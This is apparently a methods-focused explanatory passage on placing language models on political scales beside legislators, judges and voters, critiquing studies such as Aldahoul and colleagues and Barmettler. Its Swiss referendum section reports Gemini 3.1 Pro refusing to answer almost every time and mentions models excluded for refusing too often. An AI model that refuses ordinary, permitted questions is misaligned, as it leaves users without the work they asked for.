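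Bafumi and Herron set the scale's zero and unit by fixing David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, at −1 and Chris Chocola, an Indiana Republican, at 1. They also required certain liberal politicians, including Barack Obama, to have negative positions and certain conservatives, including John McCain, to have positive ones. They centred their priors on −0.6 for Democrats in Congress and 0.6 for Republicans. For voters, the centres ranged from −0.6 to 0.6, depending on how liberal or conservative the voters had said they were.

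These priors could make individual voters look more moderate than they are, because a prior has much more influence on an estimate based on 15 answers than on one based on several hundred. The median respondent gave 15 answers, while House members had 1,210 recorded votes to take part in during the first Congress alone. Bafumi and Herron say they were not confident that the estimates for individual voters had settled, but that summaries such as medians were reliable. As a check, they compared voters' estimated positions with their party identification and found a correlation of 0.77.

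Fewer than one in ten voters with a House member from their own party were more extreme than that member. This finding is about the distance between voters and members, which Miller and Stokes's correlations did not measure. It shows that members of Congress were more extreme than their voters, if the linking questions worked the same way for both groups.

Studies of language models follow the same design. Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on 1,221 bills as members of the House, decide 1,749 cases as Supreme Court justices, and answer the CES items as voters. The models received the same items as the humans, and every item that both answered is a bridging item. The study had far more bridging items for Congress than Bafumi and Herron did.

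However, they estimated three separate scales, so the difference between a model's score among voters and its score among legislators has no meaning, just as the difference between senators' and voters' scores has none when nothing links the scales. Many of the models appear on all three scales and could in principle link them as shared respondents, but only if each model kept the same position whether it answered as a voter, a legislator or a judge.

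### Pooling and projection

Once language models have answered the same items as people, researchers can add the models to the scale in two ways. In pooled estimation, they put everyone's answers in one table and estimate all the positions and item parameters together, so the models' answers help to define the scale. In projection, they use only the people's answers to estimate the item parameters and define the scale, then hold those parameters fixed while finding each model's position.

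Aldahoul and colleagues used both methods on the CES. They pooled 41 models with 60,000 respondents for their main comparison with voters, and used projection to compare base models with instruction-tuned ones. The choice of method hardly matters here, because the models make up 0.07 percent of the pooled table. If 60 percent of the people and all 41 models answer yes to an item, the pooled share of yes answers is 60.03 percent.

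Respondents far from the average influence a scale more than their number suggests, because their contribution to the variation grows with the square of their distance. If all 41 models were three standard deviations from the average person, each would contribute as much as nine typical respondents, and together they would contribute as much as 369. With 60,000 people in the data, the models would still supply only about 0.6 percent of the variation along the scale, too little to change its meaning noticeably.

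On the Supreme Court scale, by contrast, the models outnumber the humans. Aldahoul and colleagues pooled 40 models with 16 justices, of whom at most nine voted on any one case. If the justices split along ideological lines on a case while the models split in some unrelated way, about four fifths of the answers would show no ideological pattern. The pooled estimate of the case's discrimination would then be low, so the case would have little effect on the scale even though it separates the justices perfectly. If the models also differed from one another in some consistent way unrelated to ideology, the scale could measure that difference instead.

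The scale for Congress falls in between. It includes 1,327 legislators and 42 models, but most legislators were not in office for most of the votes. On a bill that only the Senate voted on, the models could supply up to 30 percent of the answers. The number of people who answered each item is therefore a better guide to the models' influence than the number of people in the table.

Similar problems can arise when both groups are human. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, shows that the standard method of scaling citizens and politicians together can produce misleading results that depend on the modelling assumptions. Jessee proposes a way to test how much those assumptions matter and to restrict which ideological dimension the analysis estimates. Projection is one such restriction because only one group defines the scale.

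Projection makes the result easier to interpret, because the scale keeps the meaning it had for people. But it relies on the common-item assumption as much as pooling does, and it gives a model a position even if the model's answers fit the human pattern badly. It also works poorly with few people. Nine votes are too few to estimate a case's cut point and discrimination precisely, so projecting models onto a scale of justices would solve one problem but create another. With small groups, the safest course is to try both methods and check whether the models' positions change.

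### Principal components and W-NOMINATE

Aldahoul and colleagues used a two-parameter model for the Court, principal component analysis for their main comparison with voters, and the W-NOMINATE program for Congress. All three methods turn a table of answers into positions, but they rely on different assumptions about how the answers arise.

For principal component analysis, researchers code the answers as numbers and subtract each item's average. They often rescale the items to vary equally. They then choose the weights that capture the most variation, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Suppose that two of three rescaled items have a correlation of 0.4 and the third is uncorrelated with both. The weights are then 0.71, 0.71 and 0, so the third item does not affect the score. The score captures 1.4 of the three items' 3 units of variance, or 47 percent.

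This method adds a fixed amount to the score for each answer, whoever gives it, and uses no cut points or probabilities. A respondent who gives the liberal answer to every item therefore has a definite score without a prior. If every weight has the expected sign, that score is the lowest the items allow. Two such respondents get the same score even if one would support far more radical policies, because no item covered those policies.

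Principal component analysis also needs an answer in every cell. It suits the CES, which asked the whole sample the same policy items. Before applying it to Bafumi and Herron's table, researchers would have to fill in the 96 percent of answers that are missing. To project a language model onto a scale of voters, researchers subtract the voters' average on each item from the model's answer, then apply the item weights estimated from the voters' answers.

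*Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* (Poole, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) describes W-NOMINATE in detail. The method starts from a theory of voting in which each vote is a choice between two outcomes, one if the bill passes and one if it fails, and both have a place on the scale. Legislators tend to vote for the outcome closer to their own position, but random influences sometimes lead them to choose the other.

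*Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* points out that models of the two-parameter kind also have a justification in terms of distance. Suppose that a yes leads to an outcome at *y*, a no leads to one at *n*, and a legislator's dissatisfaction with an outcome is the square of its distance from *x*. The advantage of a yes is then

(*x* − *n*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 2(*y* − *n*)*x* − (*y*² − *n*²).

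This has the form β*x* − α, with β = 2(*y* − *n*) and α = *y*² − *n*². The cut point, α/β, is (*y* + *n*)/2, halfway between the two outcomes. The discrimination is larger when the outcomes are further apart, so we learn less about a legislator from a vote on a small change to a law than from a vote on a large one.

W-NOMINATE replaces the squared distance with a bell-shaped curve. A legislator's satisfaction is highest for an outcome at their own position, falls as the outcome moves away and eventually levels off. If the yes outcome is at −0.5 and the no outcome is at 0.5, the program's starting values give a legislator at 0 a 50 percent chance of voting yes, compared with 85 percent for one at −0.5 and 96 percent for one at −1. The formulas differ most for someone very far from both outcomes. That person is almost certain to choose the nearer outcome in the two-parameter model, but would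 hardly care which one won under the bell-shaped curve.

The program estimates the outcomes of the votes, then the legislators' positions, then the settings that control how predictable votes are and how much each dimension counts. It repeats these steps until the results barely change. By default, it leaves out votes on which the losing side got less than 2.5 percent and legislators who voted fewer than 20 times. For the Senate of 1967 and 1968, this removed 77 of 596 votes. The program reproduced 80 percent of the remaining choices with one dimension and 84 percent with two.

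W-NOMINATE also keeps all positions inside a circle of radius 1. This limit, rather than a prior, places a legislator who always votes on the same side at or near the edge. Clinton and Jackman (2009) treat the lack of a Bayesian framework as a weakness of the NOMINATE family. They argue that the classical way of measuring uncertainty, by imagining repeated random samples from a population, makes little sense when researchers analyse some or all of the recorded votes in a particular legislature.

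Poole and colleagues warn that W-NOMINATE cannot place separate groups of legislators in one space if no legislator links them. It also gives poor estimates when voting is perfectly consistent. If every legislator to the left of each cut point votes yes and every legislator to the right votes no, the votes show the legislators' order but not the distances between them. W-NOMINATE estimates those distances from exceptions to this pattern, because legislators close to a cut point vote with the other side more often than those far from it.

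## Where models land among legislators, judges and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues applied these methods to 43 language models, on separate scales for members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. The study first appeared in 2025, and a 2026 revision added newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models look moderate compared with members of Congress and strongly liberal compared with voters. The order of some models also changes from one scale to the next, which is harder to explain.

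### The three scales

| Human respondents | Items | Method | Where the models are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress, from 2007 on | 1,221 floor votes | W-NOMINATE | Between the two parties |
| 16 Supreme Court justices, 2006–2026 | 1,749 cases | Bayesian item response model | Left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy |
| 60,000 voters in the 2022 CES | 46 survey items | Principal component analysis | All on the Democratic side |

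For the congressional scale, each model was given a description of the vote and told to pretend to be a member of the House, even though some votes took place in the Senate. It could vote yes, vote no or abstain.

The models fall between the parties on the first dimension, which runs from left to right. W-NOMINATE also estimated a second dimension, which Aldahoul and colleagues connect with civil rights and social justice. Their original paper describes the models as much more liberal on it than most Democratic members, but it is inconsistent about which end is liberal. Flipping a dimension doesn't change how well W-NOMINATE fits the votes, so the liberal end has to be identified from the members at each end. Until someone settles this, the claim about civil rights is unreliable.

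A simpler comparison of votes in the 118th Congress (2023–2025) supports the moderate placement. For each bill, Aldahoul and colleagues computed the share of Democrats and the share of Republicans who voted the same way as the model, then averaged each share across all bills. Every model was closer to one party than to the other, but most leaned much less than members of Congress do. Two versions of Llama 3.1 leaned in opposite directions, with the 8-billion-parameter model closer to Democrats and the 70-billion-parameter model closer to Republicans.

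The researchers anchored the Court scale with Antonin Scalia at the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg at the liberal end. Roberts and Kennedy are both Republican appointees who were near the middle of the Court for much of this period, so a model to their left could still be well to the right of Ginsburg. Of the 1,749 cases, 305 have no record of how individual justices voted, mostly because they are summary orders and other brief actions. These cases can separate one model from another but cannot show where any model is relative to a justice, so only the other 1,444 serve as bridging items between the models and the justices.

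Among voters, the models are closest to people who call themselves strong Democrats. This need not conflict with their moderate position among members of Congress. Bafumi and Herron found that members were more extreme than most of their own voters. If that still holds, a model could be to the left of most Democratic voters but to the right of most Democratic members. Aldahoul and colleagues' scales for voters and for Congress are not linked, so they cannot show whether this is the case.

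### Issue by issue

A liberal average can hide conservative answers on particular issues. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore computed separate scores for eight groups of CES items, setting the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. They left out four models that refused too often, gave unstable answers or tended strongly to follow the order of the options. The table shows 2022 scores on seven of the issues for the median voter and six of the remaining 39 models.

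| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Grok 3 | Mistral Large | Falcon 3 | Phi 3.5 MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| Guns | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.09 | −0.34 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | 0.13 | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.65 |
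| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 1.45 |
| Spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue. Claude 4.6 Sonnet has the same scores as GPT-4o on health and spending but is slightly to the right of the average strong Republican on guns. Ten of the 39 models are to the right of the average strong Republican on at least one issue, but on health, 32 models have the same score of −0.21.

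Identical scores are common because each issue has only a few items. Immigration has four, and 34 of the 39 models score −0.46, 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94 on it. This spacing is what we would expect if each extra conservative answer moved a model about half the distance between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. A model can therefore move from one average to the other by changing two answers. With so few items, a model can also easily score as more conservative than the average strong Republican, for the same reason that most Democrats are to the left of the average Democrat on the assault rifle ban.

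The 2024 items give some idea of which results are stable. In that year's scores, which combine guns with police, Grok 3 and Phi 3.5 MoE are again far to the right, at 1.36 and 1.63, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet is at 0.99. But Claude's score on abortion falls from 0.70 in 2022 to −0.21 in 2024, and Falcon 3's falls from 1.23 to 0.50. The 2022 figures alone are therefore not enough to describe either model as conservative on abortion.

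The 0-to-1 scale also fails where the parties hardly differ. On a group of 2024 items about Supreme Court topics, the median voter is at 0.98 and many models are at −1.51, probably because strong Democrats and strong Republicans gave similar answers. The score calculation divides by the distance between those two groups, so when that distance is small, one answer can change a score greatly.

### Whether variance measures consistency

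Aldahoul and colleagues take these mixed results as evidence that models resemble ordinary voters. They point out that voters can look moderate because they lack opinions, because they hold moderate opinions on most issues, or because they hold strong liberal opinions on some issues and strong conservative ones on others. In their view, the models look moderate because their strong opinions offset each other.

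To measure consistency, they coded each conservative answer to the 46 items as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then computed the variance of each respondent's answers, treating high variance as a sign of inconsistency. The models averaged 0.60, almost the same as strong partisans (0.61), while weak partisans averaged 0.75 and the median voter's figure was 0.79. On these figures, the average model is much closer to a strong partisan, although they write in their introduction that most models cluster around the median voter.

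There is a more serious problem with the measure. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Since +1 and −1 both have a square of 1, the average of the squares is always 1. If *m* is the respondent's average answer and *p* the share of conservative answers, then *m* = 2*p* − 1 and

variance = 1 − *m*² = 4*p*(1 − *p*).

The variance depends only on how many conservative answers a respondent gave, not on which items those were or whether the answers fit together. A variance of 0.60 means that about 18 percent of the answers, or 8 or 9 out of 46, were on the less common side. A variance of 0.79 means about 27 percent were. Since *m* is the crude liberal–conservative score, the variance measures only how far that score is from zero.

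Suppose three voters each give 23 conservative and 23 liberal answers. The first accepts every mild conservative proposal and rejects every radical one. The second is conservative on all economic questions and liberal on all social ones. The third answers at random. All three have a variance of 1, the highest possible value, even though the first voter's answers are exactly what the two-parameter model would predict for a consistent moderate.

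Aldahoul and colleagues also used a measure based on the standard error of each respondent's estimated position in a two-parameter logistic model. This measure has the same weakness. In that model, the answers affect the estimate only through a sum in which each yes is weighted by the item's discrimination. Two people who answer the same items and have the same sum get the same position and standard error, even if one of them contradicted the usual pattern on half the items.

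A better test would compare respondents at the same position. For each one, researchers could count the answers that the voters' item response functions make unlikely at that position. Gerrish and Blei's results for Ron Paul illustrate this approach, because their model mispredicted far more of his votes than a typical member's. Without such a test, the variances show only that models are about as far from the centre as strong partisans, which the scale of voters had already shown.

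### Base models and tuned models

The same point applies to the three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, where every tuned version scored to the left of its base version. Aldahoul and colleagues asked each model every item ten times and kept the most frequent answer. The table gives the number of conservative answers among items with a usable answer. The study reports percentages, so the table uses the counts that match both the percentages and the variances.

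| Model | Base version | Variance | Tuned version | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 0.97 | 9 of 42 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 0.77 | 8 of 46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 1.00 | 9 of 46 | 0.63 |

The formula reproduces all six variances to two decimal places. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the base models as about as inconsistent as the median voter, or more so, and the tuned ones as about as consistent as strong partisans. But the variances, like the shift in position, show only that the tuned models gave fewer conservative answers.

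The counts help show whether a base model near the centre has moderate opinions or none. Someone who tossed a coin for 46 items would give 23 conservative answers on average, and usually between about 16 and 30. Qwen's 21 of 45 and Falcon's 17 of 41 are well within the range of chance, but Llama's 12 of 46 is not. So the base version of Llama already leaned left, and tuning changed the balance by four answers. For the other two, tuning may have produced a political lean where there had been none, instead of moving a moderate model leftward.

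After tuning, the three models gave eight or nine conservative answers each, although their base versions had been far apart. This pattern is only suggestive, because the comparison covers three pairs and Aldahoul and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. The companies could have used similar training data or given similar instructions to the people who rated replies, and the study was not designed to separate such causes.

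### When models trade places

GLM 5 Turbo, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is among the most conservative models on congressional bills and among the most liberal on the CES items. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE shows the opposite pattern. If both scales measured the same ideology, we would expect the models to be in roughly the same order on both.

Two examples cannot show that the order is reversed in general. If the two scales ranked 40 models in unrelated ways, an average of 1.25 models would still be among the five most conservative on one scale and the five most liberal on the other. Finding two such models is unremarkable if the rankings are unrelated, and somewhat surprising if they are closely related. The correlation across all the models would be better evidence than the two most striking cases.

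GLM 5 Turbo is also a doubtful case. When the researchers slightly reworded the voter instruction, they could compare only 19 percent of its answers with the originals, because the others lacked a clear "support" or "oppose" in at least one version. For most models, they could compare 98 percent. GLM 5 Turbo's issue scores are also odd. It scores −1.23 on government spending, where 29 of the 39 models score −0.24, yet it scores 1.92 on immigration and 4.41 on a group of cultural issues in 2024. A plausible explanation is that the analysis turned its missing answers into extreme ones. For Phi 3.5 MoE, 89 percent of answers could be compared after the same rewording, so its change of place is better evidence.

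Aldahoul and colleagues' explanation is that the partisan direction of a bill or a case is rarely obvious from its text. When a survey item asks whether to ban assault rifles, anyone who follows American politics knows which party favours a ban. The description of a floor vote may mention an amendment or an appropriation without making clear who wants it. Members of Congress know who sponsored the bill and how their leaders want them to vote, but the model has only the description.

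This would also explain why the models seem moderate in Congress. When nearly all Democrats vote one way and nearly all Republicans the other, the cut point is between the parties. A model that cannot distinguish the two sides will vote with the Democrats on some of these bills and with the Republicans on others, and the position that best fits such a record is also between the parties. The common-item assumption would then fail, because the bills would discriminate sharply among legislators but hardly at all among models, and a model's position would not mean the same thing as a legislator's.

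To support their explanation, Aldahoul and colleagues compared how closely models and humans follow party lines. They coded a legislator's vote as +1 if it matched the majority of the legislator's own party and −1 if it did not. They coded a model's vote as +1 if it matched the Republican majority and −1 if it matched the Democratic one. The median variance of these scores was 0.19 for members of Congress, 0.30 for justices, 0.66 for models on bills and 0.99 for models on cases.

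They describe the models as splitting about evenly between the parties. By the variance formula, this is true of the cases, where 0.99 means a split of about 55 to 45, but not of the bills, where 0.66 means a split of about 79 to 21. The coding also makes the figure for bills hard to interpret, because a yes on a bill that both parties supported matches both majorities. If such votes all counted as Republican, for instance, a model that voted exactly like a loyal Democrat would still have a high variance.

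The models' decisions on cases were consistent, however. In an earlier test of 31 models, the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options and found high average agreement between each model's decisions on the same cases (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.87). So the models were responding to something in the cases, but it had little to do with what divides the justices. They may have failed to detect the political stakes, as Aldahoul and colleagues suggest, or they may have detected them but decided on other grounds, such as the legal arguments, because the instruction told them to act as a judge.

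That second possibility is part of another explanation for the change in order, that the three sets of items measure different things. A CES item asks what a person wants. A floor vote also reflects party loyalty, bargaining and a judgement about whether a flawed bill is better than none, and a position on a court case reflects views about the law. A model could be liberal about policy and cautious about legislation without contradiction. Researchers could test this by adding to each bill a short, neutral summary of its effects and its supporters. If the models' order on the bills then resembled their order on the CES, the obscure descriptions would explain the earlier difference. If the order on the bills stayed the same, the scales would probably be measuring different things.

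### Swiss questionnaires and referendums

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It compared models' answers to Smartvote, a questionnaire Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, with the same models' votes on real Swiss referendums. Of the 200 members of the National Council, the lower house, 184 from the six main parties had completed the questionnaire before the 2023 election.

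Barmettler applied principal component analysis to the members' answers to 67 policy questions, then projected the 66 language models onto the resulting scale, so the models had no influence on it. Two components captured 67 percent of the variation among members, and the main one ordered the parties almost exactly as political scientists do.

All 66 models were clustered to the left of the parliament's average. Neither a model's country of origin (the United States, China, France, Canada or Israel) nor whether its developer had released it openly made a detectable difference. On average, the models were closest on the scale to two parties near the centre, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte ("The Centre"). Yet the measure of agreement, which is related to OpinionQA's, was generally highest with two parties on the left, the Social Democrats and the Greens. The group a model agrees with most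 can therefore differ from the group nearest to it on the scale.

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer almost every time. The other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Models further left on the questionnaire were no more likely to side with the left in the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, though with eight models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6.

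The referendum summaries stated plainly what each proposal would do, so obscure wording is an unlikely explanation. Barmettler suggests that models support progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal involves costs and trade-offs. The caution is clear in Grok 4.20, which voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral Large, which voted yes on 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Swiss left-wing parties recommend a yes vote more often than other parties do, so a model that votes against most changes will disagree with them most, whatever its politics.

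Smartvote also asks about specific proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, so the two tests don't cleanly separate principles from concrete decisions. They also differed in that Smartvote offered four answers and included arguments for and against, while the referendums offered two answers and, in the main comparison, no arguments.

Models may also move to the centre because they remember the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, most of which could have been in its training data. A model that repeated every result would agree most with whichever party most often recommended the winning side, which is likely to be a party near the centre. Perfect memory of the results could therefore explain the move, contrary to what Barmettler argues. But memory cannot be the only cause, because DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with Die Mitte on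 88 percent of the votes while matching only 70 percent of the results.

### Motions in three other parliaments

Models do not always look centrist when tested on real legislative decisions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They kept only the part of each motion that proposed an action. Most of the models were small and are now old, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

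Chen and colleagues based their scale on the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10 on economic policy, where 10 is furthest right, and on social and cultural policy, where 10 is most traditional and nationalist. They used partial least squares to find the combinations of votes that best predict these ratings, then applied the same formula to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes, the predictions accounted for between 81 and 97 percent of the variation. Because the scale is fitted to expert ratings, the meaning of "left" and "right" does not depend on how the researchers interpret a component after the fact.

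In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. They lean left less clearly on the expert scale. Chen and colleagues call them centre-left, but in the Netherlands they score between about 4 and 6 on economic policy, on both sides of the midpoint. On cultural policy they score about 5 or 6, while the Dutch progressive parties score 1 or 2. The models are further left in Norway, and between the centre and the moderate left in Spain.

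High agreement with the left could also come from a tendency to approve most proposals. If left-wing parties vote for more motions than other parties do, a model with that tendency will agree with them most, just as Barmettler's cautious models agreed with them least. Neither tendency is strong evidence of a model's ideology. The comparison would be more convincing if it gave equal weight to motions that the left supported and motions that it opposed.

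Chen and colleagues also presented each motion again with the same text but a party's name attached, repeating this for every party in the parliament, and measured how the share of votes in favour changed. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported motions less often when they were attributed to a right-wing party. Several other models reacted similarly, although Llama 2 7B often became more favourable whichever party was named. Naming the party behind a proposal can therefore change a model's vote. This bears directly on the explanation for the American results, because the models that voted on bills in Congress lacked that information whenever the description left it out.

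## Whether a model is one respondent or a population

In the tables behind these scales, a model usually has one row, as a legislator or a voter does. GPT-4o's row on the 2022 CES scale contains 46 answers, which give it one position. Strong Democrats also have one row each, but Aldahoul and colleagues compare GPT-4o only with their average position. Comparing a single respondent with a group average can put a model to the left of the group even if the model sides with the group's majority on every item.

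### Three readings of a model's answers

| The model as | What researchers record | What they can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| One respondent | One answer to each item | Individual voters, legislators or judges |
| A population | The share of answers, or of probability, on each option | The share of a group that chose each option |
| A set of simulated people | One answer to each item for each of many described people | The individuals in a group, including which of their answers go together |

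Aldahoul and colleagues treat a model as one respondent, which lets researchers compare its position with any individual's. They could say, for example, that the model is to the left of 70 percent of strong Democrats.

OpinionQA treats a model as a population. This allows comparisons of averages and of how divided the answers are on each item, but it does not show which answers go together. Suppose a model gives the liberal answer a probability of 60 percent and the conservative answer 40 percent on a question about guns, and does the same on a question about taxes. These probabilities fit a population in which the same 60 percent are liberal on both issues, but they also fit one with the same averages in which views on the two issues are unrelated and only 36 percent are liberal on both.

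In silicon sampling, researchers simulate people by describing many respondents to the model, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, and collecting a full set of answers for each. If the simulation is accurate, it allows every comparison that a survey does. But it is little evidence of the model's own position, because a perfect simulation of the American electorate would produce the electorate's average position however the model answered without the descriptions.

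### Forty-six majority answers

Suppose that 80 percent of a group gives the liberal answer to each of 46 items, and that answers to different items are independent. If liberal answers score −1 and conservative ones +1, the group's average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6, and members' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.12. A respondent who always gives the group's most common answer scores −1, more than three standard deviations to the left of the average member. Only 0.8⁴⁶ of the members, or about 35 in a million, would score that low.

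But on every item the respondent agrees with four fifths of the group. The score is extreme only because the respondent never dissents, while nearly every real member dissents on at least one item. "More liberal than the average strong Democrat" can therefore describe a model that reproduces that group's majority views. The same is true of the CES score, which is also a weighted sum of answers. The invented percentages are realistic too, because the average variance of 0.61 among strong partisans corresponds to about 19 percent of answers on the less common side.

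Real people's answers are correlated. For example, people who are liberal on guns tend to be liberal on healthcare. Suppose half the group gives the liberal answer 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent of the time. The average is still −0.6, but nearly 5 percent of the members now score −1. In the extreme case, the same 80 percent are liberal on everything and the rest are conservative on everything, so 80 percent of the members score −1. The majority respondent is 0.4 to the left of the average in all three groups, but is extremely unusual in the first, part of a small, consistently liberal minority in the second, and typical in the third.

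Comparing the model with the full spread of individuals would distinguish these cases. If GPT-4o is to the left of 60 percent of strong Democrats, its position is ordinary for that group, but if it is to the left of 99.9 percent, hardly any person answers as it does. Researchers could calculate this percentage from the CES data. They could also place an artificial respondent who gives the strong Democrats' majority answer to every item. Provided every item's weight has the expected sign, a model to the left of that respondent must give some liberal answers that most strong Democrats reject.

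The averages are even less informative about single issues. Aldahoul and colleagues report that roughly half of the models' issue scores are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3 percent are to the right of the average strong Republican. But if an issue has four independent items and 80 percent of a group gives the liberal answer to each, 41 percent of the members give all four liberal answers and are therefore to the left of their own group's average.

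### Matching the majority

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option. Such a model cannot match the distribution of answers in a divided group, even if it always picks the group's most common answer. The researchers therefore tested whether models reproduce majority views.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" compares models with a "modal" version of each ideological group's answers, in which the most popular option has nearly all the responses. Each option's share is raised to a power, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. With a power of 4, for example, a split of 80 to 20 becomes 99.6 to 0.4. Unlike the other models, text-davinci-003 came close to the modal views of liberals and moderates on contentious topics. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99 percent.

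This helps explain the model's low alignment scores. On a two-option item that divides a group 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.6, while an even spread scores 0.9. Santurkar and colleagues warn that analyzing only modal answers would make text-davinci-003 look highly representative of Democrats. The model's answers could reasonably describe one orthodox Democrat, but treated as a population, they would describe a party with almost no dissenters.

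### How concentrated newer models' answers are

Later models show the same tendency. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 20 OpinionQA items as each of five described people. They repeated each pairing of item and person 50 times at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 percent of the pairings.

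In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 84 CES questions as a member of 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology, repeating each question 20 times per group. Similarly, the model's answers varied far less than those of the real groups, mainly because it often chose the same option every time.

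Models differ in how concentrated their answers are. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured the entropy of the probabilities six models gave to the answer options, rescaled so that an even spread scores 1. The models averaged 0.32 and the human groups 0.75. GPT-4.1 was 0.67 below the human figure, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.25 below it.

Jang and colleagues also tried newer models on a simpler task, asking them to choose between two answers with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. Across 200 calls, GPT-5.4 gave the likelier answer 77 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 99 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time. The task involves no opinions, but the results suggest that GPT-5.4's answers may vary more than GPT-4o's when a survey is repeated.

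Instruction tuning appears to make a model's answers more concentrated. In three model families, Jang and colleagues found that the tuned version reproduced requested distributions less accurately than its base version, and in the OLMo 2 family the error grew at every stage of tuning. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which drew 200 responses per question, found that tuned models varied less than people. Base models varied more than tuned ones, but they are not a simple remedy because they often gave invalid answers.

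### What repeated answers measure

At temperature zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so slight leanings can produce an extreme score. Suppose a model puts 60 percent of its probability on the liberal answer to each of 46 items. At temperature zero it gives 46 liberal answers and scores −1. At a temperature of 1 it gives about 28 liberal and 18 conservative answers and scores about −0.2. If training raised the probability of each liberal answer from 60 to 99 percent, the score at temperature 1 would move close to −1, even though the model would still favour the same answer on every item.

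Requesting a temperature of zero does not guarantee that a model will use it. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that the answers of 47 of 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, varied just as much with the setting at zero. Researchers therefore still need to repeat the questions, as Aldahoul and colleagues did.

Repeated runs at a temperature above zero estimate how often a model gives each answer to a particular prompt. Option probabilities measure nearly the same thing without the repetition, but *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research showing that tuned models' first-token probabilities often disagree with their written answers. Both measures depend on the temperature. Raising it from 1 to 2 turns probabilities of 99 and 1 percent into 91 and 9 percent, which looks like more dissent within the model but results only from the changed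 setting.

Variation between a model's runs also differs from disagreement among people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a theory by the political scientists Zaller and Feldman that a person's answer is an average of whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, so the same person can answer a question differently on different days. Variation between runs resembles this instability more than a divided public. A single question cannot distinguish the two, because 80 firm supporters and 20 firm opponents produce the same percentages as one wavering person who is asked 100 times and expresses support 80 times.

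The difference appears when researchers combine the answers to many items into one score. If a model answers 46 items independently in each run, with an 80 percent chance of the liberal answer on each, the runs' scores cluster around −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The group that is half committed and half lukewarm has the same percentages on every item, but its scores have a standard deviation of 0.32. Researchers who treated the runs as people would therefore make that group look far more uniform than it is.

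Researchers can also ask a model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer. When Jang and colleagues combined GPT-4o's answers for 100 Americans described to it, an average of 46 percent of the answers would have had to change to match Pew's results. When they asked GPT-4o to estimate the public's percentages, the figure was 22 percent. But such estimates often differ from the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues found that on 37 percent of World Values Survey questions, the answer to which a model assigned the highest percentage was not the answer it was most likely to give.

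### Simulated people

Descriptions of different people give simulated respondents lasting differences that repeated runs lack. But real people who fit the same description also disagree. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans support a policy, and the two parties are equally large. A model that gives each party's majority answer produces 100 percent support among Democrats and none among Republicans. Overall support is 50 percent in both cases, so the model matches the total while overstating support among Democrats and understating it among Republicans.

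In a real survey, support among women must equal the weighted average of support among younger and older women. A language model prompted separately about "women", "younger women" and "older women" can give figures that break this rule. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found many such inconsistencies, along with too little variety within groups.

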